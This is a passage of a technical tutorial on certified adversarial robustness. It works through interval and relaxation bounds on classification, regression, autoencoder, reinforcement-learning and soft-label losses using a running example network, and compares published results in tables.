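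In the running network, the differences are 2h2 − h1 for class 2 and 2h2 − 2h1 for class 3, and the hidden units have centre (1.0, 0.1) and radius (0.2, 0.1). The merged bound for class 2 is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4. The output box gives 0, because its highest z2 uses h1 = 1.2 while its lowest z1 uses h1 = 0.8. For class 3, both methods give −1.8 + 0.6 = −1.2. They agree because h1 does not enter z3, and h2 enters z3 and z1 with opposite signs, so the highest z3 and the lowest z1 use the same value of h2.

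The true maxima of the differences are −0.6 and −1.6, below the bounds of −0.4 and −1.2. The input (0.6, 0.4) attains both maxima, so the theorem itself adds no slack in this network, and all of the remaining error comes from the hidden layer. The bound −0.4 requires h1 = 0.8 and h2 = 0.2 together, but this corner of the IBP rectangle lies outside the triangle of reachable pairs. Merging removes the conflict between the logits but keeps this rectangle.

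Wong and Kolter's relaxation keeps part of the relation between hidden units. For an undecided ReLU whose input t lies between l and u, they allow every output on or above the ReLU's graph and on or below the straight line that joins its two end points. At h2 the input x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so

h2 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1

We can put this line into both differences, along with h1 = x1 + x2:

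z2 − z1 ≤ 0.2 − 2x2 ≤ −0.6

z3 − z1 ≤ 0.2 − x1 − 3x2 ≤ −1.4

The inputs are now the only variables, and x2 appears once in each expression, so the analysis cannot give it two values at once. The bound for class 2 is exact because the worst input, (0.6, 0.4), puts the ReLU's input at an end of its interval, where the line touches the graph. In a large network, finding the best bound under these constraints requires solving a linear program for each wrong class. Wong and Kolter avoid a solver by using the program's dual, a companion problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound. They show that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution.

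| Bounds on the differences | z2 − z1 | z3 − z1 | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output box | 0 | −1.2 | 0.833 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Merged last layer | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.679 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.585 | 0.4 | 0 |
| True maxima | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0.560 | 0.4 | 0 |

Merging affects only the last layer, so it cannot tighten the bounds on earlier layers. In Wong and Kolter's example of a network with random weights and four hidden layers of 100 units, the first output actually varies between 1.81 and 1.85, but layer-by-layer intervals put it between −11.68 and 13.47. No final step gives useful bounds when the hidden-layer intervals are too wide, so training has to make them narrow.

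### The worst-translated logit

Standard loss code takes a vector of logits, and D can be used as one. For the merged bounds, D is (0, −0.4, −1.2), and its cross-entropy is 0.679. Lee, Lee and Park (2020), in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, use a shifted version that they call the worst-translated logit. It keeps the correct class's logit at its clean value and sets each wrong class's logit to that value plus D_k, which gives (2, 1.6, 0.8) in the running network.

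Lee and colleagues point out that this vector may lie outside the region that bounds the outputs. It does here, because the output box allows at most 1.4 for z2 and 0.2 for z3. The bound is still sound because the loss is translation invariant, so we can shift every entry by the same amount without changing it. Subtracting 0.6 from each entry gives (1.4, 1.0, 0.2), which is inside the box and differs from the worst-case logits (1.4, 1.4, 0.2) only in class 2.

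Bounding the differences one at a time also works for regions that are not boxes. Lee and colleagues consider an attacker who may move the input by a limited Euclidean distance. They enclose the last hidden layer in the overlap of a box and a ball, and for each wrong class they look for the point in the overlap where the correct class's lead is smallest. Their algorithm starts from the worst point of the ball. It moves any coordinate outside the box back to the box's edge, stretches the remaining coordinates until the point is on the ball's surface again, and repeats until the point satisfies both limits. They prove that this finds the optimum in fewer steps than the layer has units.

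### From a loss bound to a certificate

If every D_k is negative, the correct class has the highest score for every permitted input, so a zero-one bound of 0 is a certificate. Gowal and colleagues and Bertsimas and colleagues also accept D_k = 0, which is safe only if the classifier resolves ties in favour of the correct class, whereas Lee and colleagues and De Palma require a strictly positive lead. In the running network, the output box gives a bound of exactly 0 for class 2, so under the strict rule it certifies nothing, while the merged bounds certify class 1.

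A low enough bound on another loss can serve as a certificate. The previous section showed that the threshold for cross-entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the merged bound of 0.679 is below it.

A cross-entropy bound above log 2 proves neither that the correct class always wins nor that an attack can succeed. With ten classes and every D_k equal to −1, the correct class is certain to win, yet the bound is log(1 + 9e⁻¹) = 1.461 because it adds an exponential for each of the nine rivals. With K classes, the bound can take any positive value below log K when all the differences are negative. Only a bound of log K or more shows that some D_k is at least zero, and even then there may be no successful attack, because the bound may be loose. It is therefore better to read the certificate from the differences when they are available.

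For the hinge loss max(0, 1 + max d_k), a bound below 1 is equivalent to every D_k being negative, so bounding the loss and bounding the differences certify the same inputs. The summed version behaves like cross-entropy. For example, two differences of −0.4 give a loss of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1 even though neither wrong class can outscore the correct one.

The thresholds also turn an average loss into a bound on the error rate. An input that the attacker can get misclassified has a cross-entropy bound of at least log 2, so the share of such inputs is at most the average bound divided by log 2. An average of 0.2, for example, limits the error to 29%. Counting the inputs without a certificate gives a bound at least as tight, because each of them also has a cross-entropy bound of at least log 2. Wong and Kolter call the share of inputs without a certificate the robust error. For their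 MNIST handwritten-digit network, it was 5.82% at ε = 0.1, and the stronger of two attacks caused an error of 4.11%.

These certificates need the correct label, which is unknown when the classifier is in use. Wong and Kolter therefore also compute the differences relative to the class the network predicts. If all of them stay negative, every input within ε gets the same prediction, so the input cannot be the result of a change of size at most ε to one that the network would have classified differently. A system can flag all other inputs as suspicious. It will flag some harmless inputs but will not miss any adversarial example made by a change of size at most ε.

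These bounds also determine the largest ε each method can certify. For small ε, the bound on z2 − z1 in the running network is −1 + 10ε from the output box, −1 + 6ε from the merged layer and −1 + 4ε from Wong and Kolter's relaxation. In each case this bound reaches zero before the bounds for the other classes do, so the methods certify class 1 for ε below 0.1, 0.167 and 0.25 respectively, and 0.25 is also the true limit. In larger networks, Wong and Kolter find the largest certifiable ε with Newton's method in five or six steps per image. On correctly classified MNIST images, it was about 0.007 for a normally trained network and about 0.1 for one trained on their bound.

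### The cost of one difference per class

Interval bounds on the score differences add little computation. The hidden box is the same for all classes, and each wrong class needs only its own row of weights W_k − W_y. Methods that trace a difference back through the whole network repeat the backward pass for every wrong class, which takes a lot of computation when a dataset has hundreds of classes.

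Wong and Kolter's method also has to compute intervals for the hidden units. This requires a pass for every input dimension and every undecided ReLU, and they say it is the part that scales worst. Their MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, which they estimated was 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. When Bertsimas and colleagues compared speeds on three image datasets, ordinary training processed 473 batches per second and Wong and Kolter's method processed 12.2.

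Bertsimas and colleagues' own provable bound was slower still, at 4.8 batches per second. It covers attackers who may change the input by a limited total amount, summed over all coordinates, and it bounds the network as a whole instead of layer by layer. For such attackers, they reduce the maximum over infinitely many inputs to a maximum over a finite list with two entries per input dimension. This list is long for images, so the method needs a lot of memory and time. They also tried a much faster version, at more than 50 batches per second, that replaces the network's outputs with linear approximations around the original input. The resulting estimates of the score differences may be too low, so using them in the loss gives a useful training signal but no certificate.

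Loss fusion, a technique from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), removes the dependence on the number of classes. Cross-entropy equals log S, where

S = 1 + Σ exp(d_k)

Loss fusion treats S as the network's only output and computes a linear bound on it in terms of the input, which takes one backward pass instead of one per wrong class. Since the logarithm is an increasing function, the logarithm of an upper bound on S is an upper bound on the loss. According to the paper, the computation required grows with network size at the same rate as for an ordinary forward pass or IBP.

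The exponentials need linear upper bounds too. An exponential curves upwards, so the straight line between its values at the two ends of an interval lies above it. In the running network, the hidden box puts d_2 between −1.2 and −0.4 and d_3 between −2.4 and −1.2. Replacing both exponentials with their lines, and h2 with its upper line from before, gives

S ≤ 2.494 − 0.175x1 − 1.449x2

The right side is largest at (0.4, 0.4), where it equals 1.844, so the loss is at most log 1.844 = 0.612. This bound is still below log 2, so it certifies class 1 without a backward pass to compute a separate bound for each class.

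The paper describes fused bounds as tighter than bounds passed through the loss by interval arithmetic, which sets every exponential to its highest value. In this example, that is true if both calculations start from the hidden box, where interval arithmetic gives a looser bound of 0.679. But two separate backward passes with Wong and Kolter's relaxation give 0.585, because they find tighter limits for the differences before the loss is applied. Loss fusion is therefore less precise here, but it needs one pass instead of two, and with a thousand classes it would need one instead of 999.

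## Squared error and other losses that add up over outputs

Networks that predict quantities, such as a temperature or a future reward, usually train on the squared error (z − t)², where z is the output and t the target. This loss falls as z rises towards t and grows once z passes t. The end of the interval with the higher loss therefore depends on where the interval lies relative to the target, so the corner rule doesn't apply. The highest loss is still at a corner of the output box, and finding it takes one comparison per output.

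### The endpoint bound

Let z lie between l and u, with centre c and radius r. Then

max of (z − t)² over the interval = max((l − t)², (u − t)²) = (|c − t| + r)²

For the proof, take any z in the interval. If z is at most t, moving it down to l takes it no closer to t. If z is above t, moving it up to u takes it further away. So one of the endpoints is always at least as bad as z, which gives the first equality. The endpoints lie at distances |c − t − r| and |c − t + r| from the target. Whatever the sign of c − t, the larger of these is |c − t| + r, which gives the second. ∎

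With several outputs the loss is a sum of such terms, and the bound is the sum of their maxima:

Σ (|cᵢ − tᵢ| + rᵢ)²

The loss at any point in the box is at most this sum, because no term can exceed its own maximum. Since the outputs vary independently within the box, it contains the corner where each output is at its worse endpoint. Every term reaches its maximum at that corner, so the bound is exact over the box. The same argument covers the mean squared error, weighted sums with non-negative weights, and the square root of the sum.

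The argument fails if the loss contains products of different outputs' errors. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of z1 and z2 in the running network for targets 2 and 1, so e₁ lies between −0.6 and 0.4 and e₂ between −0.2 and 0.4. The loss e₁² − 1.8e₁e₂ + e₂² is convex, so its maximum is still at a corner. But we can no longer choose each endpoint separately, because the upper bound of z2 gives the larger loss when z1 is at its lower bound, and the lower bound of z2 does when z1 is at its upper bound.

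For plain squared error, we set the targets to the clean outputs (2, 1, 0), so the loss measures how far the attacker can move the prediction. The output box gives a bound of 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.56. The true adversarial loss is 0.20, which the attacker reaches at (0.4, 0.4) and at (0.6, 0.6). The smallest box around the reachable outputs would give a bound of 0.24, so 0.32 of the 0.36 excess comes from the extra width of the IBP intervals. The remaining 0.04 arises because z3 reaches 0.2 only at the input (0.6, 0.4), where z1 is 1.8, which is not an endpoint of its range.

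### Why squared error fails the test for score differences

Bertsimas and colleagues exclude squared error and absolute error because they bound only the score differences, which do not determine a loss that is not translation-invariant. The endpoint bound starts from an interval for each output, so it does not need translation invariance and can be exact for both losses.

For squared error, merging the last layer with the subtraction of the target does not tighten the bound. The target is a constant, so subtracting it shifts the output's interval without widening it. A tighter bound requires a tighter interval for the output itself.

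### Four values for one loss

If z1 alone is the prediction and the target is 2, the clean loss is 0. The attacker can move z1 anywhere between 1.6 and 2.4, and IBP gives the interval [1.4, 2.4].

| Calculation | Highest squared error |
|---|---|
| True adversarial loss | 0.16 |
| Endpoint bound | 0.36 |
| Monotone split | 0.52 |
| Interval arithmetic on z² − 4z + 4 | 4.16 |

The endpoint bound exceeds the true value because no permitted input produces z1 = 1.4. With the true range [1.6, 2.4], the same formula would give exactly 0.16.

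The monotone split of the loss is max(z − t, 0)² + max(t − z, 0)². The first part never falls as z rises, so its maximum is at z = 2.4, where it equals 0.16. The second part never rises, so its maximum is at z = 1.4, where it equals 0.36. Their sum, 0.52, is a sound bound, but it adds the penalty for a prediction that is too high to the penalty for one that is too low, and a single prediction can't incur both. No other split into monotone parts gives a tighter bound, because the loss falls by 0.36 and then rises by 0.16 across the interval.

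Expanding the square loosens the bound far more. Interval arithmetic sets z to 2.4 in z², which gives 5.76, and to 1.4 in −4z, which gives −5.6. Adding 4 yields 4.16. In this example the result equals (u − t)² + 2t(u − l), so the error grows with the target even if the interval's width stays the same. Adding 100 to both the prediction and the target leaves the problem unchanged but raises the bound to 204.16.

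In the unexpanded form, subtracting the target gives [−0.6, 0.4], and multiplying this interval by itself gives [−0.24, 0.36]. The upper end is correct because the largest product of two numbers from the same interval comes from using one endpoint twice. The dependency problem again makes the lower end negative, which is impossible for a square. The true minimum of the square is 0 if the target is inside the output interval, and otherwise the squared distance from the target to the nearer endpoint.

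### Absolute, Huber and quantile loss

The proof of the endpoint bound requires only that the loss never rises before the target and never falls after it. Many regression losses have this shape. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) defines several that depend only on the size of the error, e = |z − t|. The absolute error is e itself. The Huber loss is ½e² if e is at most δ, and δe − ½δ² beyond that. It limits the influence of outliers because it grows only linearly for large errors. The ε-insensitive loss is zero for errors up to a fixed margin and equals the excess for larger ones. None of these losses decreases as e grows, so we bound them by replacing e with |c − t| + r.

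Quantile loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates differently. To predict a value that the outcome stays below with probability q, we train the network on a loss of q(t − z) if the prediction z is below the target t and (1 − q)(z − t) if it is above. The endpoint further from the target then doesn't always have the higher loss, so we have to evaluate the loss at both endpoints.

| Loss for z1, target 2 | Adversarial | Bound over the box |
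|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Huber, δ = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.175 |
| ε-insensitive, margin 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Quantile, q = 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Quantile, q = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The last bound is tight. With q = 0.1 the loss mainly penalises predictions that are too high, so its maximum is at 2.4, which the attacker can reach. The lower end of the interval is unreachable, but that doesn't loosen this bound.

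### Gaussian likelihood with a predicted variance

Some networks predict a variance v along with a mean m, so that they can report how uncertain a prediction is. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of the target under a Gaussian is

½ (log v + (t − m)²/v)

The two outputs interact because the variance v divides the squared error. But for every positive v, the loss increases with the distance between the mean m and the target t, so the worst mean is always the endpoint further from t. If E is the distance from that endpoint to t, the loss becomes log v + E²/v. This falls until v reaches E² and rises afterwards, so its maximum is at an endpoint of the interval on v. Evaluating the loss at both endpoints and taking the larger value therefore gives a bound that is exact over the box.

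Suppose m lies in [1.4, 2.4] with target 2, so the largest squared error is E² = 0.36, and v lies in [0.1, 0.5]. The loss is 0.649 at v = 0.1 and 0.013 at v = 0.5, so the worst case is a wrong, overconfident prediction. If v lies in [0.5, 2] instead, the worst case is v = 2, where the loss is 0.437. Bounding log v and E²/v separately on the first interval would give 1.453 instead of 0.649, because it would use v = 0.5 in the first term and v = 0.1 in the second.

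### A bound on an autoencoder's objective

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, applied endpoint bounds to a variational autoencoder. In such a model an encoder network turns an image x into a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each of a set of hidden numbers, 50 in their experiments. The model draws these numbers at random from the corresponding Gaussians, and a decoder network g reconstructs the image from the resulting vector z. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. Apart from constants, its negative is the average over the random draws of

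‖x − g(z)‖²/(2σ₀²) + ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ²)

where σ₀² is a fixed variance for the pixels. The attacker changes the image slightly so that the model considers it improbable, which means making this expression large.

Each term has its maximum at an endpoint. The μⱼ² terms are squared errors with target 0, and σⱼ² − log σⱼ² falls until the variance is 1 and then rises. The reconstruction error adds a complication because the attacked image is also the target, so each target pixel can move by ε as well. If the decoder's output for a pixel with original value x has centre c and radius r, the bound becomes

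(|x − c| + r + ε)²

This is sound but has some slack, because it lets the target and the reconstruction move independently although both depend on the same image.

The bounds also have to pass through the random draw. The model computes each hidden number as μⱼ + σⱼnⱼ, where nⱼ is Gaussian noise, so for fixed noise the sign of nⱼ determines which bound on σⱼ to use. This gives a bound for one draw. Averaging it over all possible draws would bound the ELBO, and the training algorithm estimates that average from a single draw per image.

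The paper's formulas give the smaller endpoint value as a lower bound on a square, which is wrong when the interval contains the target. In the running example, this rule would give 0.16, although the clean loss is 0. This mistake doesn't affect training, which needs only upper bounds on the squares. The printed objective also has a sign error. It adds the smaller squared reconstruction error, but a lower bound on the ELBO has to subtract the larger one.

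Condessa and Kolter trained models on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with several values of ε. The table shows the ELBO on unaltered test images, followed by its certified lower bound at the ε used in training. Higher values are better.

| Training ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.36 / −28.36 | −76.13 / −76.13 |
| 0.01 | −32.35 / −36.06 | −92.74 / −111.55 |
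| 0.02 | −33.97 / −39.21 | −97.39 / −132.14 |
| 0.05 | −36.78 / −44.39 | −105.17 / −193.91 |
| 0.1 | −43.41 / −54.49 | −138.55 / −296.52 |

At ε = 0.1 the gap between the two values is about 11 on MNIST and 158 on CIFAR-10, so the guarantee for photographs is weak. A PGD attack on ten MNIST digits at ε = 0.1 lowered the ordinary model's ELBO from −28.28 to −113.97, but lowered that of the model trained at 0.1 only from −41.31 to −50.06. The ELBO of a model trained at just ε = 0.01 fell from −31.10 to −59.08, so much of the protection came with only a small loss of quality. Robust models generated less sharp digits, and their CIFAR-10 samples were blurs.

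### Squared error in reinforcement learning

In value-based reinforcement learning, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Deep Q-learning trains the network to minimize the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target B, which is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the best value in the next state. This is a regression loss, although the agent uses the outputs to choose between actions.

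Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, studied an attacker who alters what the agent observes. They compute B from unaltered observations, so it is a constant, and IBP provides an interval for Q(s, a). The endpoint bound on the loss is

max((B − lower Q)², (B − upper Q)²)

They add to this a similar term for every action the agent did not take, with the unperturbed Q-value as the target. These terms keep the intervals on those actions' Q-values narrow. When ε = 0, the added terms vanish and the whole expression reduces to the ordinary loss.

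The paper calls this a strict upper bound on the perturbed loss, but an attacker could push the squared error above it by altering the network's value for the state. The networks compute Q as the sum of a value for the state and an advantage for each action, and the paper bounds only the advantage, holding the state's value at its clean level. This makes sense for protecting decisions, because the state's value is the same for all actions and cannot change their order.

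They also tested a penalty based on how much the chosen action's interval overlaps with each alternative's, with more weight on alternatives that have much lower Q-values. Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 10 and the alternative a Q-value of 1, both with radius 2, and B is 10. The squared-error objective adds 4 for each action, 8 in total, even though the intervals [8, 12] and [−1, 3] are so far apart that the attacker cannot change the choice. The overlap penalty is zero, even with the safety margin they require.

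Their experiments on Atari games started from a normally trained agent, which had learned for 6 million steps, and continued with 4.5 million steps of robust training. The objective gave a weight of 0.8 to the ordinary loss and 0.2 to the robust term, while ε rose gradually to 1/255. For the game BankHeist, the mean rewards without an attack and under PGD attacks of three sizes were:

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
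|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Endpoint bound | 1318.5 | 1268.5 | 1258.0 | 1063.5 |
| Overlap penalty | 1349.5 | 1349.5 | 1348.0 | 1182.5 |

The endpoint bound accounts for most of the improvement, but the overlap penalty does better in every column. With the overlap penalty, the action provably could not change in 98.1% of cases, against 81.4% with the endpoint bound. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) adopts the overlap version for the same reason. A tight bound on a loss is of limited use if the loss penalises changes that don't affect the agent's behaviour.

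Overlap has no obvious meaning when actions are continuous, as in controlling a robot's joints, so for such tasks Oikarinen and colleagues used a bound on the training loss. Their policy network outputs the mean of a Gaussian over actions, and the variances do not depend on the state. The probability density of an action then depends on its squared distance from the mean, divided in each coordinate by the variance. For actions that turned out well, the worst case is the lowest density, which occurs at the largest distance and therefore at an endpoint of the interval in each coordinate. For actions that turned out badly, the worst case is the highest density, which occurs at the smallest distance. This can be inside the interval, and they correctly search all of it, not only the endpoints. On a simulated walking robot, the strongest attack reduced the ordinary agent's reward from 3635 to 670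 and the robust agent's from 5251 to 3895. On another task, Half Cheetah, the ordinary agent did better than the robust one without an attack and under weak attacks, and did worse only under the strongest attack.

None of these bounds limits the reward. Changing a single early action can alter the rest of the episode, so a low loss at each step does not guarantee a high total reward. Robustness to small changes in each pixel also may not carry over to other kinds of change. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that ordinary agents withstood changes in brightness, contrast and rotation better than agents trained with the methods of Oikarinen and colleagues.

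### Penalising the size of the output set

Multiplying out the endpoint bound shows what a network learns from it:

(|c − t| + r)² = (c − t)² + 2r|c − t| + r²

The first term is the squared error at the centre of the interval, and the other two penalise the radius, more heavily when the centre is far from the target. Recent work on certified regression also adds a size term to an accuracy term, but chooses the size term freely.

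Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, enclose the outputs in a zonotope, which consists of a centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Outputs that share a coefficient move together, so a zonotope keeps some of the relations that a box loses. In the running network, write the inputs as 0.5 + 0.1a and 0.5 + 0.1b. Their method replaces the undecided ReLU by a line plus an error term with its own coefficient e, which gives

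z1 = 1.95 + 0.15a + 0.25b − 0.05e

This puts z1 between 1.5 and 2.4, and the endpoint bound for target 2 drops from 0.36 to 0.25.

Koller and colleagues do not train on that bound. Their loss is

(1 − τ) · (loss at the centre) + (τ/ε) · (size of the zonotope)

where τ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. They measure size by the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the zonotope's vectors, divided by the number of outputs. The gradient of this size pulls every point of the set towards the centre, whereas IBP training follows the gradient at the worst corner only. The price is that the loss no longer bounds anything. For z1 the size is 0.296, so with squared error, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 the loss is 0.032, well below the adversarial loss of 0.16. The guarantee has to come from a separate check of the output set.

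Their experiments are on classification. They trained a six-layer convolutional network and tried to certify each test image with a single zonotope pass. The table gives the percentages for clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, averaged over the best three of five runs.

| Dataset | ε | IBP training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.8 / 95.6 | 98.8 / 95.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 72.3 / 46.9 | 82.7 / 39.6 |
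| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 46.5 / 36.8 | 63.9 / 37.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 9.6 / 2.9 | 16.7 / 0.02 |

Set-based training gave higher clean accuracy on every dataset, but certified accuracy was clearly lower on two of them and almost zero on TinyImageNet. Small output sets help certification only if they are small compared with the correct class's lead over the other classes. On MNIST, the interval widths of the output sets summed to 1.85 on average after set-based training, against 4.77 after IBP training.

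The approach has since spread to control problems. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses losses on whole output sets to train barrier certificates, functions that prove a system starting in a safe state never enters an unsafe one. An ordinary loss is computed at only finitely many points, which is not enough for such a proof.

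For regression, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build the monotone split into the network by making it the difference of two subnetworks whose outputs never fall as the inputs rise. Evaluating both subnetworks at the lowest and highest inputs is then enough to bound the output. IBP gives the same interval on such a network but took 10 to 11 times as long in their tests.

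Their training loss is the squared error at the original input plus β times the width of the output interval. This is not an upper bound on the adversarial loss either. In the running example, the clean error is 0 and the width is 1, so with β = 0.05 the loss is 0.05. The interval is still sound, so applying the endpoint bound to it after training can certify the squared error.

The table shows results for different values of β on a one-dimensional test function and on Tanks, a simulated system. Each result gives accuracy as R² (the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain), followed by the ratio of the interval's width to the width of the range found by sampling.

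| β | Test function | Tanks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 / 1.821 | 1.000 / 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 / 1.024 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 / 1.004 | 0.999 / 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.985 / 1.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.939 / 1.000 | 0.865 / 1.000 |

A small penalty removed almost all the slack without reducing accuracy, because many different pairs of subnetworks represent the same function and training can find a pair with a tight interval. Once the interval matches the true range, a larger β can narrow it only by making the function flatter, which lowers accuracy.

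Flattening is particularly harmful in engineering, where the output may vary a lot. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) train networks to replace slow physical simulations whose inputs, such as material properties, are known only as intervals. They aim to find the true range of the output, whether wide or narrow. One method they compare trains a network to predict the two ends of the range directly, using the squared error of each end and a penalty if the predicted lower end exceeds the upper one. This does not guarantee that the simulation's results lie between the two predictions. They also test IBP, whose intervals contain every output of the network, but the network only approximates the simulation. Fingerhut and colleagues note the same limit for their own intervals, which bound the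 network's output but not that of the system it imitates.

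## Soft labels, the Brier score and box overlap

For squared error, we can find the worse end of each output's interval separately. For most of the losses below, the worse end of one interval can depend on the values of the other outputs, so finding the highest loss in the output box is harder. These losses include cross-entropy when its label gives weight to more than one class.

### Labels that spread their weight

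A soft label gives each class i a weight tᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The cross-entropy becomes a weighted average of the losses for the individual classes:

loss = −Σ tᵢ log pᵢ = log Σ exp(zⱼ) − Σ tᵢzᵢ

Label smoothing makes such labels by taking a fixed share of the weight from the correct class and spreading it evenly over all classes, which discourages the network from becoming extremely confident. With three classes and a share of 0.15, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). In distillation, the weights are the probabilities that another network, the teacher, assigns to the classes.

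The derivative of the loss is

∂loss/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

With a single correct class, every tᵢ is 0 or 1, and the loss either only falls or only rises as zᵢ increases. When tᵢ is between 0 and 1, the loss falls as zᵢ increases until pᵢ reaches tᵢ, then rises. Suppose there are two classes with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the second class's score minus the first's lies between −6 and −1. At −1, the first class has a probability of 0.731 and the loss is 0.413. At −6, its probability is 0.998 and the loss is 0.602. The attacker therefore raises the loss most by making the network more certain of the right answer.

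The loss is still convex in the logits, so its maximum over the box is at a corner. Checking all 2ᴷ corners for K classes would give the exact bound. There are only 8 corners for the running network, but about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand classes.

### Three bounds for a smoothed label

In the running example, the output box is [1.4, 2.4] × [0.8, 1.4] × [0, 0.2]. With the label (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the clean loss is 0.558 and the adversarial loss is 0.670, reached at the input (0.6, 0.4).

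The monotone split is the quickest bound. The log-sum-exp never falls as the logits rise, so we evaluate it at the upper bounds and −Σ tᵢzᵢ at the lower bounds. This gives 2.791 − 1.300 = 1.491. The bound equals the loss with all logits at their upper bounds, 0.551, plus the weighted average width of the intervals, 0.94, so it can never be smaller than that width.

A tighter bound maximizes −log pᵢ over the box separately for each class, then takes the weighted average of the maxima. The maxima are 0.833, 1.872 and 2.777, which give a bound of 0.983. The bound is sound because no point in the box can exceed any of the three maxima. It has some slack because the maximum for class 1 occurs at z1 = 1.4, while the other two occur at z1 = 2.4.

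*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound of this form, −Σ tᵢ log pᵢ with each probability at its lower bound, for labels with one correct class. It uses the loose term-by-term formula for the lower bound on pᵢ. With soft labels, this gives exactly the same bound as the monotone split, 1.491, so the averaging helps only if the probability bounds are tight.

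The exact value is 0.893. To find it without trying every corner, we compare the tight probability intervals with the label weights:

| Class | Range of pᵢ over the box | tᵢ | Sign of pᵢ − tᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.435 to 0.774 | 0.9 | always negative |
| 2 | 0.154 to 0.445 | 0.05 | always positive |
| 3 | 0.062 to 0.163 | 0.05 | always positive |

No derivative of the loss changes sign on this box, so the loss is monotone in each logit there. It is highest at the worst-case logits, (1.4, 1.4, 0.2), where it equals 2.233 − 1.340 = 0.893.

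The same comparison works on score differences. Wong and Kolter's theorem does not cover soft labels, because the loss can fall when a difference rises, so we need lower bounds on the differences as well as upper ones. Merging the last layer with the subtraction puts z2 − z1 between −1.2 and −0.4 and z3 − z1 between −2.4 and −1.2. The derivatives of the loss with respect to both differences stay positive on these intervals, and the bound drops to 0.759. This certifies class 1, because the loss would be at least 0.857 if another class tied with it or beat it.

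### The sign check

This comparison works for any differentiable loss whose partial derivatives we can bound over the box:

1. Compute an interval for each partial derivative.
2. If an interval has no negative values, fix that output at its upper bound. If it has no positive values, fix it at its lower bound.
3. Recompute the intervals for the remaining outputs, with the chosen ones fixed, and repeat until nothing changes.

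Each step is sound for the same reason as the corner rule, so some worst point lies on the smaller box that remains. The derivative intervals then only have to hold on that smaller box, where they are often narrower.

With the label (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), for example, the first round fixes both z1 and z2 at 1.4 but leaves z3 undecided, because p3 ranges from 0.062 to 0.163. Once z1 and z2 are fixed, p3 ranges only from 0.110 to 0.131. All of these values are above 0.1, so z3 goes to its upper bound, and the exact bound is 0.953.

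If the loss is convex and m outputs remain undecided, comparing the loss at 2ᵐ corners still gives the exact answer. With smoothed labels, this comparison is most likely to be needed on the inputs that the network classifies best, because the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to the correct class's output is no longer certain once the upper bound on that class's probability passes 0.9.

When m is too large for a search, we can replace the logarithm with a tangent. The logarithm lies below all its tangents, so for every s > 0

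loss ≤ log s − 1 + Σ max(exp(zᵢ)/s − tᵢzᵢ)

where each maximum compares the two ends of one logit's interval. Any positive s gives a sound bound, and a search over this single number finds the best one. For the label (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) the best s gives 0.893, the exact value. In general the tangent leaves some slack, but the work grows in proportion to the number of classes instead of doubling with each one.

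### Divergence from a teacher or from the clean prediction

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ tᵢ log(tᵢ/pᵢ), measures how far the probabilities p are from a reference distribution t. It equals the soft-label cross-entropy minus the entropy of t, Σ tᵢ log(1/tᵢ). The entropy is constant when t is fixed, so subtracting it from any bound above gives a bound on the KL divergence. For the same reason, the two losses have identical gradients with respect to the student's logits, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* proves.

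A divergence from the network's own clean prediction measures how far an attacker can shift the predicted probabilities, whether or not the predicted class changes. The sign check has difficulty with this loss because the box contains the clean output, where every pᵢ equals tᵢ, so all derivatives are zero. In the running network, each derivative takes both signs around that point, so the check fixes none of the logits. The largest divergence at the box's eight corners is 0.109, again at the worst-case logits.

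| Calculation | Label (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Divergence from the clean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 0.670 | 0.019 |
| Exact over the box | 0.893 | 0.109 |
| Tangent, best s | 0.893 | 0.115 |
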